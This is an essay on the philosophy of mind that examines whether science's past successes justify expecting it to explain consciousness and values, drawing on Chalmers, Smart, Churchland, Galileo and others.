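# Does the past success of science justify expecting it to explain consciousness and values?

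## What the argument says and what "explaining" can mean

Since the seventeenth century, natural science has replaced older accounts of the planets, magnets, disease and living things. It has so far not done the same for consciousness, meaning what it is like to see red or be in pain, or for values, meaning what is good or right and why people believe that it is. Many philosophers and scientists expect science to explain these too, in large part because of its record in other domains. This inference is the argument from past success.

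Philosophers mostly meet the argument in defences of physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Daniel Stoljar's *Physicalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) illustrates this dependence with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two such pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ in their dots. Physicalists think that minds, economies and living things depend on the physical world in the same way, so an exact physical copy of the world would include every pain and every court ruling. Most philosophers who work on the definition of physicalism think this dependence is necessary but not quite sufficient, because one kind of dualist could accept it too. This dualist holds that mental facts differ in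 nature from physical facts, but that the physical facts make them inevitable.

Physicalism is a view about what exists, not about how to study it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it does not imply that psychologists should hand their work over to neuroscientists or physicists, even in the long run.

### The argument in four steps

A compact statement comes from Philosophical Disquisitions' *Mind-Body Physicalism (Part One)* (2011), a blog post in which the philosopher John Danaher reworks an argument from William Jaworski's textbook on the philosophy of mind. In paraphrase:

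1. If one type of explanation has done better than another across a broad range of subjects, it will probably do better on further subjects as well.
2. Physical explanations have done better than non-physical ones across a broad range of subjects.
3. The relation between mind and body is a subject that needs an explanation.
4. So physical explanations will probably do better than non-physical ones on the relation between mind and body.

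Jaworski goes straight from science's record of success to the conclusion. Danaher added the opening premise to make the inductive rule explicit, and he does not think it makes the argument stronger or weaker. The conclusion is still only probable, but that is a weak objection, since everyone relies on induction, including dualists. A critic has to give a reason why this particular induction fails, which for Danaher means showing that mind-body relations are quite unlike the cases in the record.

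Jaworski offers four such cases. People once attributed magnetism to spirits inside magnetised objects, and physicists now attribute it to the electromagnetic force. People thought that gods or other intelligences moved the planets, until Newton's law of gravity, and later Einstein's curved spacetime, accounted for the orbits far better. People once thought vital spirits were needed to explain living things, and biologists now explain them by the mechanics of metabolism and reproduction. People once blamed abnormal behaviour on demonic possession, and doctors now trace much of it to damaged tissue or to the chemistry and electrical activity of the brain. Danaher repeats the list but says that he is not a historian and does not know whether anyone ever explained magnetism by spirits.

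"Doing better" here has its usual scientific meaning. Danaher presumes that the physical explanations did better because they were simpler, gave people more power to predict and manipulate, or made the observed facts more probable. The conclusion is therefore a fairly weak comparative claim. It would still be true if the best physical account of the mind were poor, as long as the non-physical accounts were worse.

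### Reduction, extension and explaining away

Three quite different outcomes all go by the name of explaining something, and Jaworski's cases contain all of them.

Reduction means showing that a thing is nothing over and above more basic things that science already accepts. Heat in a gas, for instance, is the energy of moving molecules. A thing that is reduced in this sense still exists, and nobody concluded from the kinetic theory of gases that heat doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* applies the same reasoning to the mind, so that if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real.

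Extension means adding a new basic entity or law to science. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain it with the mechanical processes in their existing theories, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added charge and electromagnetic forces as basic entities with their own laws. Physicists have since used charge to explain a great deal, but they do not explain charge by anything simpler.

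Explaining something away means showing why people believed in a thing that does not exist, as with demonic possession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, this differs from reduction in that the new theory contains nothing one could sensibly identify with the old thing. The theory of electromagnetic radiation overturned much of what people had believed about light, but physicists still concluded that light is a form of such radiation, so light was reduced. Demons were explained away because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. The line is not always sharp, and W.V.O. Quine doubted that there was any real difference between repudiating pain in favour of a bodily state and identifying pain with that state.

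Sorted this way, the four cases are less alike than the list makes them look. Each contains something people wanted to explain and something they had posited to explain it. The posits, which were spirits, celestial intelligences and demons, are all gone from the science. The things people wanted to explain stayed, but they did not all get the same treatment. Life is a fair example of reduction. Magnetism, by Chalmers's account, is an example of extension. Planetary motion arguably is too, since Newton's physics contained forces such as gravity as well as atoms and the void. So perhaps half of a list that physicalists use to support reduction consists of cases in which physicists had to add to what they counted as fundamental.

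Someone who accepts the argument should expect different things of consciousness depending on which past case they take as the model. If the model is heat, neuroscientists will one day show that a felt pain is just certain activity in the brain. If the model is electromagnetism, scientists will find new basic laws stating which physical processes come with which experiences. Chalmers hopes for this outcome and calls his position naturalistic dualism. Finding such laws would be a scientific success by the standard Maxwell set, and it would make physicalism false. If the model is demonic possession, researchers will show why people are convinced that they have felt experiences when they have none. Chalmers thinks this last outcome is impossible because experience is one of the things to be explained, not something posited to explain them.

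A physicalist might answer that the electromagnetic outcome doesn't threaten physicalism, because whatever physicists add to their theory becomes physical by being added, as charge did. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, Stoljar discusses a good test of this reply from the philosopher Alyssa Ney. Suppose that in the year 3000 the evidence forces physicists to put irreducible mental entities into their theory. Someone committed to believing in whatever physics contains would then believe in them. Stoljar judges that such a person is not, intuitively, a physicalist, which seems right. If "physical" covers anything that science might ever include, physicalism rules out little and hardly needs a record of past successes to support it.

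The two outcomes differ even more for values. A reduction would identify goodness with something scientists can study, such as the well-being of conscious creatures, so there would be moral facts to discover. Explaining values away would show why people believe in moral truths even though there are none. Either result could be reported as science having explained morality.

### Three conclusions of different strength

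People also draw conclusions of different strength from the same record. The most modest, which Stoljar finds in the linguist Noam Chomsky, is that the methods of the sciences offer the best hope of a theoretical understanding of the world, and therefore of consciousness in particular. This is advice about where to put one's effort, and it can be good advice even if the effort fails. Very few critics of the argument from past success object to this advice, and Chalmers does not.

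A bolder conclusion is that science will produce an explanation. Stoljar calls the general form of this view epistemic optimism, the idea that human beings can use the scientific way of understanding to explain the whole world. One can accept the advice about method and reject the optimism. The philosopher Colin McGinn, for example, argues that the problem of consciousness is too hard for minds as limited as ours. If McGinn is right, success with planets and magnets doesn't make an explanation likely, because those were problems humans could solve.

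The strongest conclusion drawn from science's past success is that physicalism is true, and there is more than one way to argue for it. Zanotti (2022), in *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, describes an argument that relies on a prediction: materialistic science has succeeded before, so it will eventually produce a materialistic account of consciousness, so physicalism is true. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk (2007), in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind*, gives an argument that does not require anyone ever to work out how the brain produces experiences such as the taste of coffee. He argues that all phenomena that do not involve minds, from chemistry to astronomy, have turned out to be physical in a broad sense that includes kidneys and digestion, and that this is some evidence that mental phenomena are physical too. He compares this to finding that every non-carnivorous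 plant runs on biochemistry, which would be some evidence that carnivorous plants do as well. Melnyk traces the reasoning to a 1959 paper by J.J.C. Smart.

The three conclusions are partly independent of one another. Physicalism could be true while the explanation stays out of human reach, and science could produce a theory of consciousness on which physicalism is false, as Chalmers hopes. Danaher's conclusion fits none of the three exactly. Danaher goes beyond advice about method by forecasting which explanations will win, but doesn't say that the winner will be any good.

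Stoljar warns that intellectual culture is now so overwhelmingly physicalist that people accept much weaker arguments for physicalism than against it. He concludes that the popularity of the arguments for physicalism is poor evidence of their quality, not that they are bad. His warning applies mainly to the boldest conclusion.

### Consciousness: functions and felt experience

The word "consciousness" covers several things, and science's past success bears on some more than others. Chalmers divides the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems concern what a system can do, such as tell stimuli apart, bring information together, report its own states, focus attention, control behaviour, and sleep and wake. Each calls for a functional explanation, which shows how a system performs some task by specifying a mechanism that performs it. Explaining how people report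 their mental states, for example, means finding the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available to speech. These problems are easy only relative to the hard one. Chalmers guesses that the details will take a century or two, but he sees "every reason to believe" that cognitive science and neuroscience will succeed.

The hard problem is to explain why a system that does all this also has phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Chalmers contrasts this with explaining genes. Someone who grants that biologists have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that they have not explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", since being a gene is just performing that function. Chalmers argues that someone who grants that neuroscientists have explained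 how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but asks why any of it comes with experience, has made no such mistake and is asking a further question.

He applies the test to a theory by the biologists Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain binding, the process by which the brain combines an object's colour and shape after handling them separately. But the theory doesn't explain why binding should feel like anything.

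The argument from past success is fairly uncontroversial for the easy problems, and the dispute is over the hard one. Some philosophers deny that there is a hard problem. Chalmers names Daniel Dennett among those who hold that once scientists have explained functions such as access and report, no further phenomenon remains to be explained. On that view, all of consciousness is the sort of thing scientists have explained by mechanisms before, so their past success is directly relevant to it. Most of the argument about consciousness is over whether explaining the functions leaves anything unexplained.

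### Values: what people value and what is valuable

For values, the division is between descriptive questions, about what people value and why, and normative questions, about what is in fact good, right or worth valuing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, William FitzPatrick points out that the word "morality" is used in both senses. When a biologist discusses how morality evolved, the word refers to observable facts about human beings, for example that they make moral judgments, feel guilt and resent cheats. When someone asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers, the word refers to how people ought to live, and a survey of existing moral codes would not answer the question.

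Everyone in this debate accepts that science can address the descriptive questions. For example, many people feel a special duty to their families, and natural selection may have favoured creatures that look after their kin. Researchers can test this explanation without taking a view on whether the duty is real. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris thinks that there are right and wrong answers about values and that science can help to find them. But in *A New Science of Morality, Part 3*, Harris (2010) too distinguishes a purely descriptive science of morality from the project of thinking about moral truth and how to maximise well-being, which he calls normative.

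This affects how the four steps apply to values, which have to replace mind-body relations as the subject that needs an explanation. That works well enough for moral beliefs and feelings, which have causes like anything else. It is much less clear that the normative question is a request for an explanation at all. Someone who knew the complete causal history of the belief that people should help strangers could still ask whether people should help them.

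The two kinds of question are connected, though. FitzPatrick notes that if there are moral truths and people can grasp them, those truths may partly explain why people hold their moral beliefs. People might believe in equal human dignity partly because humans do have equal dignity, in which case a purely evolutionary account of the belief would be incomplete even as a description. A scientist who says that evolution and brain activity fully explain moral beliefs has therefore taken a side on a philosophical question.

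Two objections recur against both versions of the argument. The first is that it begs the question. It assumes that consciousness or values are like the domains science has explained in the respects that made those explanations possible, and critics deny this uniformity assumption. The second is that it overgeneralises from selected successes, because the people who list the solved puzzles choose which ones to include.

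## The case that consciousness will be explained as earlier puzzles were

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave an early and unusually careful version of the argument from past success in a public lecture in Edinburgh in November 1868. In *On the Physical Basis of Life*, he argued that every living thing, from a nettle to a whale, consists of the same basic stuff, which biologists called protoplasm. Every sample chemists had examined contained the same four elements, and organisms readily turn one another's protoplasm into their own, as a person does by eating mutton. Plants build protoplasm from carbonic acid, water and nitrogen salts. Huxley saw no break in the series from lifeless compounds to living matter.

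He then compared life with water. Nothing about hydrogen and oxygen suggests what water will be like, yet nobody supposes that a special "aquosity" enters the gases when they combine. Chemists assumed that the properties of water came from its components, although in 1868 they could not show how. Huxley asked what better reason there was to believe in "vitality" than in aquosity. If the activity of a fungus results from the molecules of its protoplasm, and human protoplasm is essentially the same, he saw no logical way to deny that human thoughts, including those he was expressing, result from molecules too.

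He appealed to history only after this. He told the audience that scientific progress had always meant explaining more by matter and causation and banishing spirit and spontaneity. He predicted that physiologists would keep adding to what matter and law can account for, until it covered everything people know, feel and do.

Huxley had a fairly weak reason for including feeling in this prediction. He classed intellect, feeling and will with bodily movement because that is how they appear to everyone except the person who has them. Explaining that person's own experience is roughly what Chalmers later called the hard problem. Huxley's lecture gives good reason to think physiology will cover whatever other people can observe, but it contains little about what the person feels.

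Huxley also insisted that he was not a materialist. He thought "matter" and "spirit" were both names for unknown causes of our states of consciousness. He preferred the materialist vocabulary because it connects thought with the rest of nature and suggests experiments, whereas the vocabulary of spirit had produced no results. So he gave advice about method and made a forecast about physiology, but he rejected physicalism as a claim about what exists.

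### Smart and the one exception

Ninety years later the philosopher J.J.C. Smart drew the conclusion that Huxley had refused. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), he observed that science was increasingly showing organisms to be physico-chemical mechanisms, and he expected it to explain human behaviour in the same terms. Only sensations would then remain outside the physical account, and he found such an exception "frankly unbelievable".

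Smart's main objection to treating sensations as something extra is that basic laws of nature would then have to link them to brain processes. He borrowed the name "nomological danglers" for such sensations from the philosopher Herbert Feigl, because they would hang from the physical world by these laws. He considered the comparison with electromagnetism, where physicists did have to add new laws. He expected more new laws, but he expected them to govern simple things such as particles. A law about sensations would have to link each one to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, and no known basic law does anything like that.

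This worry is more specific than a general appeal to success, and it applies directly to the laws that Chalmers hopes for. But it is still an induction from laws that scientists found in domains where they were not trying to explain felt experience. Smart himself called the passage "largely a confession of faith".

Smart uses science's past success to put the burden of proof on dualists. He spends most of the rest of his paper answering eight objections, to show that no philosophical argument forces anyone to be a dualist. He claims that sensations are brain processes in the way that lightning is an electric discharge. The words differ in meaning but refer to the same thing, and people can talk about lightning without having heard of electricity. He is least confident in his answer to the objection that a sensation's quality, such as the yellowness of an after-image, seems to be a further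 property even if the sensation is a brain process. He replies that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when they really see an orange. This report leaves open whether what is going on is physical. But his reply requires people to be able to report that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he is not sure that they can.

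Neuroscientists can show that sensations are correlated with processes in the brain and not in the heart or liver, but Smart thought no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences and experiences cause nothing. He compared the epiphenomenalist to Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who believed that the earth began about 4000 BC with its fossils already in place. No evidence can refute Gosse, but scientists reject his theory because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart likewise rejected dualism on grounds of simplicity.

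The comparison is somewhat unfair to a dualist who hopes for a few simple laws. The admission about experiments is also a problem for the argument from past success. If every experiment would come out the same under physicalism and epiphenomenalism, so would the experiments behind science's past successes. Those successes can then favour physicalism only indirectly, through a preference for simple theories.

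### Churchland on arguing from ignorance

The philosopher Patricia Churchland, who works closely with neuroscientists, described her attitude in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (1995) as cautious optimism, based chiefly on "the nature of the progress behind us". She is better known for attacking the reasons others give for pessimism.

Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, accuses those who set consciousness apart of a well-known fallacy, the argument from ignorance. They infer that because scientists understand very little about a phenomenon, science can never explain it, or never in physical terms. The conclusion doesn't follow, and adding "I cannot imagine how they could" only reports a psychological fact about the speaker. Churchland cannot imagine how the brain keeps the body at a constant temperature, and she regards this as an uninteresting fact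 about herself. Her high school biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and Aristotle could not imagine how a complex animal could come from a fertilised egg.

She also doubts that Chalmers's easy problems are easy. A person's signature looks recognisably the same whether they hold the pen in either hand, a foot or the mouth, and when she wrote, neuroscientists did not know how the brain manages this with such different muscles. In her view, there is a broad range of problems that neuroscientists do not yet understand, and Chalmers has wrongly divided them into two sharply different kinds.

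The charge of arguing from ignorance is fair against anyone who doubts that science will explain consciousness only because they can't see how the explanation would go. Chalmers argues instead that functional explanations explain only functions, and that experience is not a function. Churchland replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, that neuroscientists could explain attention, memory and other functions without explaining consciousness. She points to evidence that attention and awareness are closely connected, since people who are wide awake can fail to notice a stimulus until they attend to it. If the connection is as close as some neuroscientists suspect, explaining one may explain much of the other. But Chalmers can accept all of this evidence, because it concerns when people become aware of things.

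Churchland says that whether neuroscience will succeed is an empirical question, and that none of her replies is positive evidence for a reduction of the mind to the brain. The replies only remove one reason for expecting failure.

### Rosenberg and Pigliucci

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of science, argues from the success of physics that neuroscientists will eventually explain the mind. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (National Humanities Center, 2009), a summary of his views, he reasons that physicists' success at explanation, prediction and technology would be an inexplicable coincidence if their picture of reality were wrong. In that picture, everything consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of basic particles, and the facts about them fix all the other facts. He infers that the mind is the brain.

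Rosenberg's 2011 book, *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*, applies this reasoning to the classic arguments on the other side. Descartes argued that he could doubt the existence of his body but not of himself as a thinker, so he could not be his body. Thomas Nagel argued that no amount of neuroscience would let anyone know what it is like to be a bat. Feser's critical review, *Reading Rosenberg, Part X* (2012), quotes the central passages. Rosenberg grants that Descartes's argument "looks absolutely airtight", and he admires Nagel's. But he holds that both conclusions are false, even though "we don't know where the slips occur". In his view, nobody who accepts science has to find the mistakes, because five hundred years of scientific progress outweigh the arguments.

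It can be reasonable to reject an argument before finding its flaw. Zeno argued that a fast runner can never catch a slow one, and people were right to reject his conclusion long before mathematicians could explain the error. But people had seen runners overtake each other. Nobody has observed a brain process being a pain in that way, and science's success with planets and magnets is much less direct evidence. Descartes believed in mechanical explanations for the planets and for the bodies of animals, and he saw no conflict between them and an immaterial mind. How much five hundred years of scientific success counts against his view therefore depends on how much the other domains reveal about minds, which the two sides dispute.

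Rosenberg also complains that people who make these arguments cheat by demanding that neuroscientists explain introspection and then denying them the tools to do it. Feser answers that the arguments are meant to show that those tools can't explain it. He adds a version of the exclusion argument, on which science succeeded elsewhere by reclassifying felt qualities as features of the mind.

Rosenberg expects science to explain the mind partly by showing that much of what people believe about their minds is false. The outcome he expects from neuroscience is closer to science's rejection of demons than to its explanation of heat. He thinks introspection is thoroughly unreliable. One of his examples is blindsight, in which people who report no visual experience can still identify features of what is in front of them. He concludes that there is no enduring self and that thoughts are not really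 about anything.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist, makes a milder case in a two-part essay for his newsletter. The first part of Figs in Winter's *Physicalism and consciousness* lists five lines of evidence for physicalism:

- Every mental state that researchers have examined has a counterpart in the brain. In experiments on binocular rivalry, for example, researchers show a face to one eye and a house to the other, and what the person sees flips back and forth although the images don't change. Activity in different brain areas rises and falls with the image the person reports seeing.
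- Psychedelic drugs alter experience in repeatable ways that depend on the dose.
- Consciousness seems to have emerged gradually in evolution, with no obvious point at which to insert a soul.
- The mind develops as a child's brain develops, and it deteriorates in dementia.
- Physics appears to be causally closed, meaning that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

The first four are good evidence that experience depends on the brain, and strong evidence against a soul that could function without one. They aren't evidence against Chalmers's view, because his laws would tie each experience to a physical process and so would predict the same results. Against this kind of dualism, Figs in Winter appeals instead to simplicity, as Smart did.

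Pigliucci concedes that consciousness has not had its "urea moment", a reference to Friedrich Wöhler's 1828 synthesis of urea from an inorganic salt, which Pigliucci counts as the first blow against vitalism. In the second part of Figs in Winter's *Physicalism and consciousness* (2026), he predicts that if an explanation of consciousness ever arrives, it will be physical. His reasons are that the alternatives have done worse and that every successful explanation of anything relevant to the mind has been physical. He regards this as a commitment about where to look, not a dogma that science has all the answers. The forecast is very close to Danaher's comparative conclusion, and it is hard to test because Pigliucci allows that the explanation may not come for a long time.

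### Things that science was never going to know

A related argument appeals to failed predictions about the limits of science rather than to its successes. People have often said that science could never answer some question, and they have often been wrong, so those who now say this about consciousness are probably wrong too.

The standard example is Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who founded positivism and wanted to confine knowledge to what science can establish. In 1835 he wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would never, by any means, learn their chemical composition. His reason was that chemists identified what a thing was made of by treating a sample with heat or reagents, but astronomers could not take a sample of a star and received only its light.

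Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, but wrong to assume that light carries no information about chemistry. The German optician Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, without knowing what caused them. Around 1860, a few years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element, when hot enough to glow, gives off light at its own set of wavelengths. Kirchhoff also showed that a cooler vapour of the same element absorbs those wavelengths. The dark lines therefore came from particular elements in the sun's outer layers, and Kirchhoff identified sodium and iron among them. Within a few years the astronomer William Huggins and the chemist William Allen Miller had identified elements in bright stars the same way.

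Churchland also uses the composition of the stars, along with two cases in which scientists misjudged how hard a problem was. Before 1900 astronomers thought that more data would explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's general relativity. Before 1953 many biologists believed that they would have to learn how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass on traits. The discovery of DNA's structure solved the problem of inheritance first, and protein folding was still unsolved when she wrote. She concludes that people who know little about a subject are bad at guessing which of its problems are hard. That counts against confident optimism about consciousness as well as confident pessimism.

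Whether Comte's mistake is a warning about consciousness depends on why someone thinks consciousness can't be explained. Comte thought astronomers could never get the evidence they needed, but they got it with a new instrument. Some doubts about consciousness are like his, such as the complaint that nobody can observe another person's experience, and for these his mistake is a fair warning. Chalmers's doubt is different, because it would remain even if neuroscientists had every fact about the brain they could want. Some claims of impossibility have also held up. A well-tested law rules out perpetual motion machines, and a mathematical proof rules out constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass. People who argue that consciousness is beyond physical explanation think they have a reason of this kind, while their critics think their reason is no better than Comte's.

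The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such prohibitions go wrong because mystery is a fact about someone's state of mind, not about the thing they find mysterious. The same phenomenon can baffle one person and be routine to another, so nothing is mysterious in itself. Someone who infers a special ingredient in nature from their own bafflement has mistaken their ignorance for a feature of the world. He thinks believers in a vital force made this mistake about life, and that their answer left life as puzzling as before. Churchland had made much the same point when she called the mysteriousness of a problem "an epistemological fact about us".

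The point is correct, but it shows only that bafflement is not by itself evidence for anything non-physical. The bafflement may still never end. McGinn, in *Ignorance, Error, and Mystery*, agrees that mystery is a form of ignorance but argues that some of it may be permanent, because human faculties are limited and reality contains too much for our brains to take in. That premise is hard to deny, but it implies only that some things will stay unknown. An optimist can accept this and still doubt that consciousness is one of them.

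### Which mental phenomena people place beyond science

If the intuition that science can't explain the mind is only a failure of imagination, we would expect it to be strongest for the most complicated phenomena. The psychologists Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo collected evidence on this in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2018), which reports six studies with about 1,400 people. Of these, 299 were Berkeley undergraduates and the rest were recruited from an online marketplace for paid tasks.

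In the first study, 317 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love, reaching for objects and using language, and how uncomfortable that idea made them. Each person then rated all 46 on one of six features. The researchers averaged the ratings for each phenomenon and looked at which features went with doubt that science could fully explain it. A negative number in this table means that the more a phenomenon had the feature, the less people thought science could fully explain it.

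| Feature of the phenomenon | Correlation with "science could one day fully explain it" |
|---|---|
| It involves a feeling that only the person having it can know | −0.67 |
| It is unique to humans | −0.51 |
| People have conscious will over it | −0.39 |
| It is central to a person's identity | −0.39 |
| It indicates abnormal functioning | +0.32 |
| It is complex | −0.06 (not significant) |

The first feature mixes several ideas, so a second study with 218 people separated them. The best single predictor of doubt about science was privileged access, meaning that only the person having the experience can truly know they are having it. Whether there is something it is like to have the experience also went with doubt, but it added nothing to the prediction beyond access and introspection. The three features overlap heavily, so this ranking is less secure than the finding about complexity. Privileged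 access was again a strong predictor in the last two studies, which used 92 phenomena. Among the Berkeley students, who had taken four psychology courses on average, the number of courses was unrelated to how much they thought science could explain.

People seem to doubt that science can explain something when an outside observer has to take someone's word for it, rather than when it is complicated. Gottlieb and Lombrozo conclude that people think science is limited by its third-person point of view. This is roughly Nagel's reason for doubt, so it is harder to dismiss the intuition as an inability to picture a complicated mechanism.

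The studies measured what people believe, and many people could share the same mistake, so the results don't show that the intuition is right. An optimist might also suspect that people deny what they dislike, because the more uncomfortable an explanation would make people, the more they doubted that science could provide one (a correlation of 0.92). The researchers point out that the influence could run in either direction, or that both judgments could have the same sources. The doubt also wasn't especially strong. The average rating in the last two studies was about 4.8 out of 7, slightly on the side of thinking that science could explain these things.

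### The argument from causal closure

The last item on Pigliucci's list works quite differently from the other four. Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, then when someone touches a hot pan and pulls away, a complete chain of physical causes runs through the nerves to the muscles, and the movement needs nothing else to bring it about. Philosophers use this to argue for physicalism in four steps:

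1. Conscious experiences have physical effects. Pain, for instance, makes people pull their hands away.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two fatal bullets strike at once.
4. So experiences are not something separate from the physical causes.

According to the philosopher David Papineau, scientists came to accept the second step surprisingly late. In the seventeenth century Leibniz thought that the conservation laws of his mechanics ruled out a mind moving matter. Newton's physics reopened the question because it set no limit on the kinds of force in nature, and many scientists long believed in special vital or mental forces. In the 1840s James Joule, Hermann von Helmholtz and others established the conservation of energy. That ruled out a mental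 force that creates energy from nothing, but not one that conserves energy as gravity does. Papineau thinks the decisive evidence came from physiology in the first half of the twentieth century, when biochemists and neurophysiologists studied the workings of cells in detail, including the electrical signals of neurons, and found only ordinary physical forces. He thinks this is why so many philosophers became physicalists in the 1950s and 1960s. Smart's paper fits the pattern, since it begins its argument with the remark about organisms as physico-chemical mechanisms.

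This evidence is much narrower than science's general record. It depends on whether physicists have found that apparently special forces come down to a few basic ones, and whether physiologists who looked inside living bodies found any exceptions. Astronomers' success with the planets and the explanation of magnetism have no bearing on whether something non-physical ever affects a neuron. The argument requires that pain makes hands move, but not that pain is like magnetism or disease. It would be just as good if no neuroscientist ever explained why pain hurts.

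The argument still relies on induction, because physiologists have studied a small share of neurons, many of them in animals or in dishes, and the result must hold throughout a conscious human brain. But this requires much less extrapolation than inferring that science will explain pain because it explained the motions of the planets.

Critics can deny that anyone has shown the physical world to be causally closed. The conservation of energy applies to systems that nothing outside acts on, so it can't by itself show that nothing outside acts on the brain. And nobody has followed every cause of a single voluntary movement through a living human brain. When Pigliucci writes that non-physical causes conflict with "literally everything we know from physics and neuroscience", he overstates what physics alone establishes. The physiological evidence is harder to answer, because a dualist who denies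 closure has to expect some neurons to behave in ways their physical causes don't account for, and physiologists have not found any.

The other main reply is epiphenomenalism, which accepts closure and denies that experiences have physical effects. Huxley came to hold a view of this kind. In the 1868 lecture he said that human volition "counts for something" in the course of events, but in 1892 he added a note that, more accurately, it is the physical state expressed by volition that counts. On this view, pain never makes anyone pull a hand away, and nobody ever says "I am in pain" because of the pain. Most philosophers find that very hard to believe, but closure gives them no further argument against someone who is prepared to believe it. Their remaining objection is Smart's, that the extra laws make the world needlessly complicated.

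## The case that science succeeded by setting consciousness aside

Some critics of the argument from past success accept science's whole record, including what physiologists have found in neurons, but deny that it bears on felt experience. They argue that physical science did so well partly because its founders left felt qualities, such as colours and tastes, out of their account of the physical world, so its later successes are no evidence that it can explain those qualities. This is the exclusion argument, and its proponents usually trace the omission to a few pages by Galileo.

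### Galileo's division of qualities

Near the end of *The Assayer*, a 1623 polemic about comets, Galileo asks what heat is. He cannot think of a body without giving it a shape, a size relative to other bodies, a place, a time and some state of motion or rest, but he can easily think of it without a colour, a taste or a smell. He concludes that tastes, smells and colours are "no more than mere names" as far as the object is concerned.

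Galileo explains this with tickling. A hand that strokes a marble statue and then a living man makes the same movement both times, but only the man feels a tickle. It would be a mistake to say that the hand has a power of tickling in addition to its motion and touch. He thinks that colours, tastes and smells are like the tickle, and that they would not exist without living creatures.

He still proposed physical causes for some sensations. He suggested that tastes come from particles of various shapes and speeds striking the tongue, warmth from moving fire particles entering the body, and high notes from rapid waves in the air and low notes from sparser ones. He admitted that he understood very little about vision and passed over it.

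In *A Post-Galilean Paradigm* (2019), the philosopher Philip Goff reads these pages as a deliberate restriction of science. He argues that Galileo moved the qualities into the soul, which he took to lie outside the domain of science, so that he could describe everything else in mathematics. Goff imagines Galileo returning today and saying that of course physical science can't explain consciousness, because he designed it for quantities. Galileo's text only partly supports this reading. The usual English translation places the qualities "in the consciousness", but the one in McGinn's *Heat, Color, Shape, and Taste* has "in the sensitive body". In a comment on O'Grady's review *Galileo's Error* (2020), Filip Buyse points out that the Italian is *corpo sensitivo*, and he infers that Galileo left the qualities open to physical research. Galileo's remarks about tongues and air waves fit that inference.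 But the exclusion argument depends on what physicists went on to do, not on what Galileo intended.

### The argument step by step

1. Since Galileo, physicists have described bodies by what they can measure, such as size and motion and, later, mass and charge.
2. They have treated felt qualities, such as the look of red, as effects that bodies have on perceivers, and have not explained the qualities themselves.
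3. The successes of physical science are successes in explaining what remained.
4. So those successes are no evidence that physical science can explain the felt qualities.

This is a claim about evidence, and it is easiest to assess in terms of probability. A piece of evidence supports physicalism over dualism only if physicalism made it more likely:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence given physicalism) ÷ P(evidence given dualism)

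A dualist such as Chalmers expects physical explanations of planets, magnets and disease as firmly as a physicalist does. Science's success in explaining them is therefore about equally probable under either view, so it barely changes the odds between the two.

A commenter on *Swinburne of "siphoning off"* (2007), a post by the philosopher Victor Reppert on his blog Dangerous Idea, argued that science's past success is evidence against dualism. If someone deals a 1, 2, 3 and 4 from one of two decks, one sorted and the other shuffled, they are probably dealing from the sorted one. The argument would work if dualism predicted a shuffled deck, but Chalmers's dualism predicts a deck that is in order except for one card, consciousness, which nobody has turned over.

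The exclusion argument is weaker against the physiological evidence for causal closure, which still counts against dualists who think that minds act on neurons.

The four steps also don't show that science will fail. Reppert goes further and writes that the successes are reasons to suppose nobody will give a mechanistic account of the mind. That conclusion needs another premise, that scientists cannot extend the method to what they left out. Nagel, Swinburne, Feser and Goff each support this premise in a different way, and they disagree about what should replace physicalism.

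### What Nagel, Swinburne, Feser and Goff add

Thomas Nagel gave the main reason for the further premise in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Scientists understand a thing better as they rely less on how it appears to creatures with particular senses. Lightning looks like a flash to people, but an alien scientist without eyes could still learn what it is. Experience is different because how it appears to the creature having it is what needs explaining, so a scientist who sets that appearance aside moves further from the subject. Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false. Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos* notes that he said at the start and end of the paper that nobody yet had any conception of what a physical explanation of a mental phenomenon would be.

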